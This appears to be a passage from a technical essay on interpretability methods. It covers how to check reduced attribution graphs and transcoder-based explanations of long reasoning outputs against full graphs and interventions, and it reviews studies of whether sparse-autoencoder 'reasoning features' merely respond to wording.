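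Building the reduced graph adds little time. On short prompts, Hanna and Ameisen built graphs with 7,500 features in seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and in a minute or two for the 14B model. They left out the remaining features as unlikely to be important, and this test shows whether the omitted features matter for the analyst's own text.

A simple measure of the loss is the share of influence that the reduced graph keeps:

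$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in K} I_s}{\sum_{s \in F} I_s}$$

Here $F$ is the set of all active features, $K$ is the set that the reduced graph keeps, and $I_s$ is the influence of feature $s$ in the full graph. The analyst should also count how many of the full graph's 50 most influential features are in $K$, since a graph can keep 90% of the influence and still omit an important feature.

$R$ counts a chain of ten near-identical features ten times. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this problem when they score pruned graphs. They add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token, then measure how much of the influence still traces back to the input tokens. This score can understate the loss because removed features with opposite effects can cancel within an error node.

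The test passages should come from the long output or from similar outputs, because an approximation that works on ordinary prose may fail on a derivation. Several targets in the same passage can share one set of backward passes, but they are less informative than the same number of targets from different passages.

### Does the loss grow with length?

The analyst can change only the length by keeping the same target and giving the model the 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens before it. Cutting earlier text can change the prediction itself, so it makes sense to drop targets whose probability changes a lot.

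The numbers in this table are invented, to show how such a test might turn out:

| Invented results | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 7,500 features, influence kept | 91% | 86% | 81% |
| Limit of 7,500 features, top 50 kept | 49 | 47 | 44 |
| Window of 200 tokens, influence kept | 95% | 83% | 64% |
| Window of 200 tokens, top 50 kept | 49 | 41 | 29 |

The window looks like the better shortcut at 250 tokens but is clearly worse at 1,000, so an analyst who had tested only the shortest length would have picked the wrong shortcut.

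Predicting the loss at 10,000 tokens is much harder. The graph with 7,500 features loses 9%, 14% and then 19% of the influence as the length doubles, or another 5 percentage points each time. If that continued, it would keep 64% at 10,000 tokens. But the same losses also roughly fit a power law, which would leave only 34%. A full graph at 2,000 tokens would help to decide between these predictions, and would take about two hours in theory or nearly three days at the slower speed. Even then, the test would be better at detecting a bad approximation than at confirming that a good one still works at 10,000 tokens.

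### Intervening in the long output

At full length, the analyst can test the causes that an explanation names:

1. Write down which features or sentences are supposed to matter, and how later features and the answer should change without them.
2. Suppress them in the original model and measure the effect.
3. Do the same with random groups of equal size, and compare.

The random features have to be active, come from the same layers as the features being tested, and have similar activations and a similar distance from the target. A group chosen purely at random would consist almost entirely of inactive features, so almost any explanation would look good by comparison. Control sentences should be similar in length and position to the sentences being tested.

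Another invented table shows three possible results for the wrong answer at token 9,000. The values are falls in the answer's log-probability.

| Suppressed group (invented) | Predicted | Measured | Largest of 19 random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit, token 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Choice of method, sentence 40 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Doubt about the result, sentence 300 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

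The features for the wrong digit have about as much effect as predicted. The features for the choice of method have no more effect than a random group, so the analyst should drop them from the explanation. The features for doubt have a large effect that the graph doesn't account for, perhaps because they changed what the model attended to. A group that doesn't matter would still have a larger effect than all 19 random groups about one time in 20.

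Some intervention tests are too easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention stays frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment repeats the calculation behind the edge. If the graph shows feature A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. Checking whether C also weakens is more informative.

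The analyst's choices can also make the result look better than it is. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. An analyst using this method should either fix the strength and layers beforehand or repeat the same search for every random group.

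### Keeping the later text or letting the model write on

After suppressing something at token 2,000, the analyst can run the model on the original remaining 8,000 tokens and see how their probabilities change. Alternatively, the analyst can have the model write many new continuations from that point and compare the answers.

| | Keep the later text | Let the model write on |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one group | process 10,000 tokens | write 100 continuations, 800,000 tokens |
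| Time for one group, in theory | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Six named groups, each with 19 random ones | 48 seconds | 13 hours |
| What it measures | probability of each later token | how often each answer occurs |

The two methods can disagree because keeping the text fixed tends to hide causes that act through later words. In the problem about pens, the model wrote 96, then 76, then 38. Suppose the analyst suppresses the features for 96 at the end of step 1. If the later text stays fixed, the model can still read "76" in step 2 and halve it, so the probability of "38" may hardly change. If the model instead generates the later text again, it may write a different number in step 2 and reach a different answer.

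The altered model may instead redo the multiplication in other words and still arrive at 38. The probability of step 2's exact wording would then fall sharply when measured on the original text, even though the answer in the new continuations would not change. The original text can also become implausible, since the altered model might never have written it.

Random sampling makes the wording of new continuations differ even without an intervention, so the analyst can compare answers or ideas but not individual tokens. The analyst also has to decide how long to suppress a feature. Suppressing it only at its original tokens tests whether that occurrence mattered, while suppressing it at every later token tests whether the continuation depends on the concept at all.

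A sensible approach is to test every group on the fixed text and rerun the most important ones with new continuations. A group with no effect on the fixed text may still be worth rerunning if later sentences repeat its content.

Fixed text also lets the analyst test whether features act through attention. The analyst runs each intervention twice, once with the original attention patterns and once letting the model recompute them. A large difference between the results means that the suppressed features acted partly by changing which tokens the model attended to. This comparison isn't possible for new continuations, because they have no original attention patterns.

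### Errors that a full graph already contains

A reduced graph can match the full one perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

The dictionary misses part of the model's computation, which the attribution graph represents as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. Completeness is the share of the direct input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the input tokens. On one example prompt, completeness was 0.78 with per-layer transcoders and 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, but the replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. In the per-layer graph, the other 63% of the influence led back to error nodes.

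The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. If each step keeps 78% of the influence in the per-layer case and 80% in the cross-layer case, the totals are $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, close to the actual scores. The worked example uses a per-layer dictionary, so an analyst should expect a large share of the influence to be unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits.

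A dictionary can imitate the model's output better without being better for graphs. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-2 in which further training reduced the KL divergence between the substitute model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Another reason is that the features may not work the way the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the substitute model to a model organism in biology, where researchers draw conclusions from a similarity they seldom test. Matching outputs are weak evidence of similarity, because two models can reach the same token in different ways. The rate of agreement also depends heavily on the text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6B model agreed with the original's most likely next token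 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary agreed about half the time, on a test without easy cases.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanisms more directly by making the same change in the original model and in the substitute with its error terms restored. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The predicted size of an effect became much less reliable than its direction, and larger dictionaries predicted size less accurately. Part of the problem may be that the substitute keeps the original normalisation factors, while the real model recomputes them. In a 36-layer model, it is therefore much more important to test a layer-5 feature's predicted effect on layer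 30 by intervention than its predicted effect on layer 6.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how similarly a transcoder and the MLP it replaces respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between their responses was only about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron. The other features alone reached a similarity of about 0.05.

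They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In transcoders with about 128,000 features and 64 active per token, almost the same as one layer of the example dictionary, only 13% of features had a close match in the other run. The matched features accounted for 22% of the activity, or about 14 of the 64 features active at a token. An analyst could therefore check whether an important feature reappears in a second dictionary. Training one for a single layer of the example would in theory take about four H100-hours.

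Features without a match may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often have features for specific word pairs that no single neuron represents, though they are unsure whether the model uses these features. They also have preliminary evidence that the links across layers in cross-layer transcoders are unfaithful. They studied base models on mostly English text and didn't test larger interventions.

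Freezing attention hides another part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that were active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The same gap could appear in a long derivation whenever the model picks one of several earlier results.

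Standard graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names switch off. When the model invents an answer, it may be because these features were inactive, which a standard graph would not show. Comparing two similar prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unknown name, can reveal these features.

### The study of supposed reasoning features

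*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (ICML 2026), warns that supposed reasoning features may respond to wording. They tested features that researchers would normally link to reasoning.

They first selected features in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web text, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each SAE feature's maximum activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average maximum activations on reasoning and ordinary text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations covering six models. In the main experiments, the selected features had an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated reasoning from other text.

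Next, the researchers took a few of the tokens that most activated a feature, usually three single tokens or one or two short phrases, and inserted them into ordinary text. A feature that detects reasoning shouldn't respond much to a few stray words. In the main experiments, 45–90% of the features became noticeably more active, with a *d* of at least 0.2. In additional tests on Gemma 2 models, the share was as low as 43%.

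These totals include weak effects. The share of features with a *d* of 0.8 or more was 23–66% in the main experiments and 8% or less in the Gemma 2 models, so how much the features depend on single words varies a lot between models and dictionaries.

For each feature that passed, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detects and try to prove that guess wrong. Gemini wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of 117 more from three other models. Many features responded to openings such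 as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations on reasoning text contain a fixed signal of size 1 for a word like "wait", plus a signal for the reasoning itself. The reasoning signal has the same total size but varies over 100 directions, so it measures only about 0.1 in each. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every value leaves 0.7 of the word signal, or 49% of its squared size. The same penalty sets nearly all the small values to zero, leaving about 0.04% of the reasoning signal's squared size. This loss happens even if the dictionary has a perfect direction for every part of the reasoning.

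The study is strong evidence against trusting the usual selection method, but weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. A feature that responds both to "wait" and to real changes of mind would fail the token test. The search for counterexamples is also very demanding, and without a known reasoning feature to try it on, we can't easily tell whether any feature could pass. Ma and colleagues say that reasoning may be spread over many features.

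Their small steering experiment is inconclusive. They strengthened three features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the changes as minimal, but one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Strengthening the feature that much may simply have damaged the model, and steering with a random direction of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

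Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. Wang and colleagues come closest. Their chunk-level dictionaries still detected much of the backtracking after the words that signal it were gone, which suggests that the problem comes partly from training dictionaries on single tokens.

The result matters for pooled timelines, such as a chart of doubt over the example's 500 sentences, because Ma and colleagues used the same maximum that an analyst would use for a sentence. An analyst could expose many such cases with little computation by inserting the words most associated with the feature into 100 ordinary passages and rewording 20 of the sentences where it is active.

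### Few comparisons on the same long text

Very few studies compare a reduced analysis with a full analysis of the same long text, and none seems to do so for feature graphs of a reasoning output with thousands of tokens. Researchers usually test a shortcut on a separate task. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested whether their graphs could identify wrong steps, and tests of FlashTrace measured how well it found relevant input. Such results show that a method is useful, but not which parts of the full graph it lost.

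*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* comes closest to testing what an approximation has lost. It compares graphs of the same conversations built with features for whole turns and with ordinary token features. For each of 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, the researchers strengthened the source of each of the 40 strongest edges and measured the effect on its target, making 36,000 interventions across three types of dictionary. The graphs almost always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. Predictions of its size were less accurate for turn-averaged features than for token features, and accuracy fell as conversations got longer. But the token graphs also combined each feature's values over a turn, so they weren't full graphs, and testing only the strongest edges can't show what either version left out.

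The choice of dictionary seems to matter more for some questions than for others. In one test, the researchers wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight user messages, each related to one of the paragraphs. Both kinds of graph attributed more influence to the right paragraph every time, and the increases differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The two graphs disagreed much more about a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to repeating itself. The turn-averaged graph led back to features for jailbreak attempts and nuclear weapons, while the token graph led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The researchers prefer the turn-averaged graph because it makes more sense. It may well be right, but suppressing both sets of features would test this better than judging how plausible their labels are.

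For simpler methods that score tokens, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares full and windowed versions on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows reduced the running time for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds and lowered the faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54. The average loss is modest, but it can hide larger losses on a few texts where the window cut off the passage that mattered.
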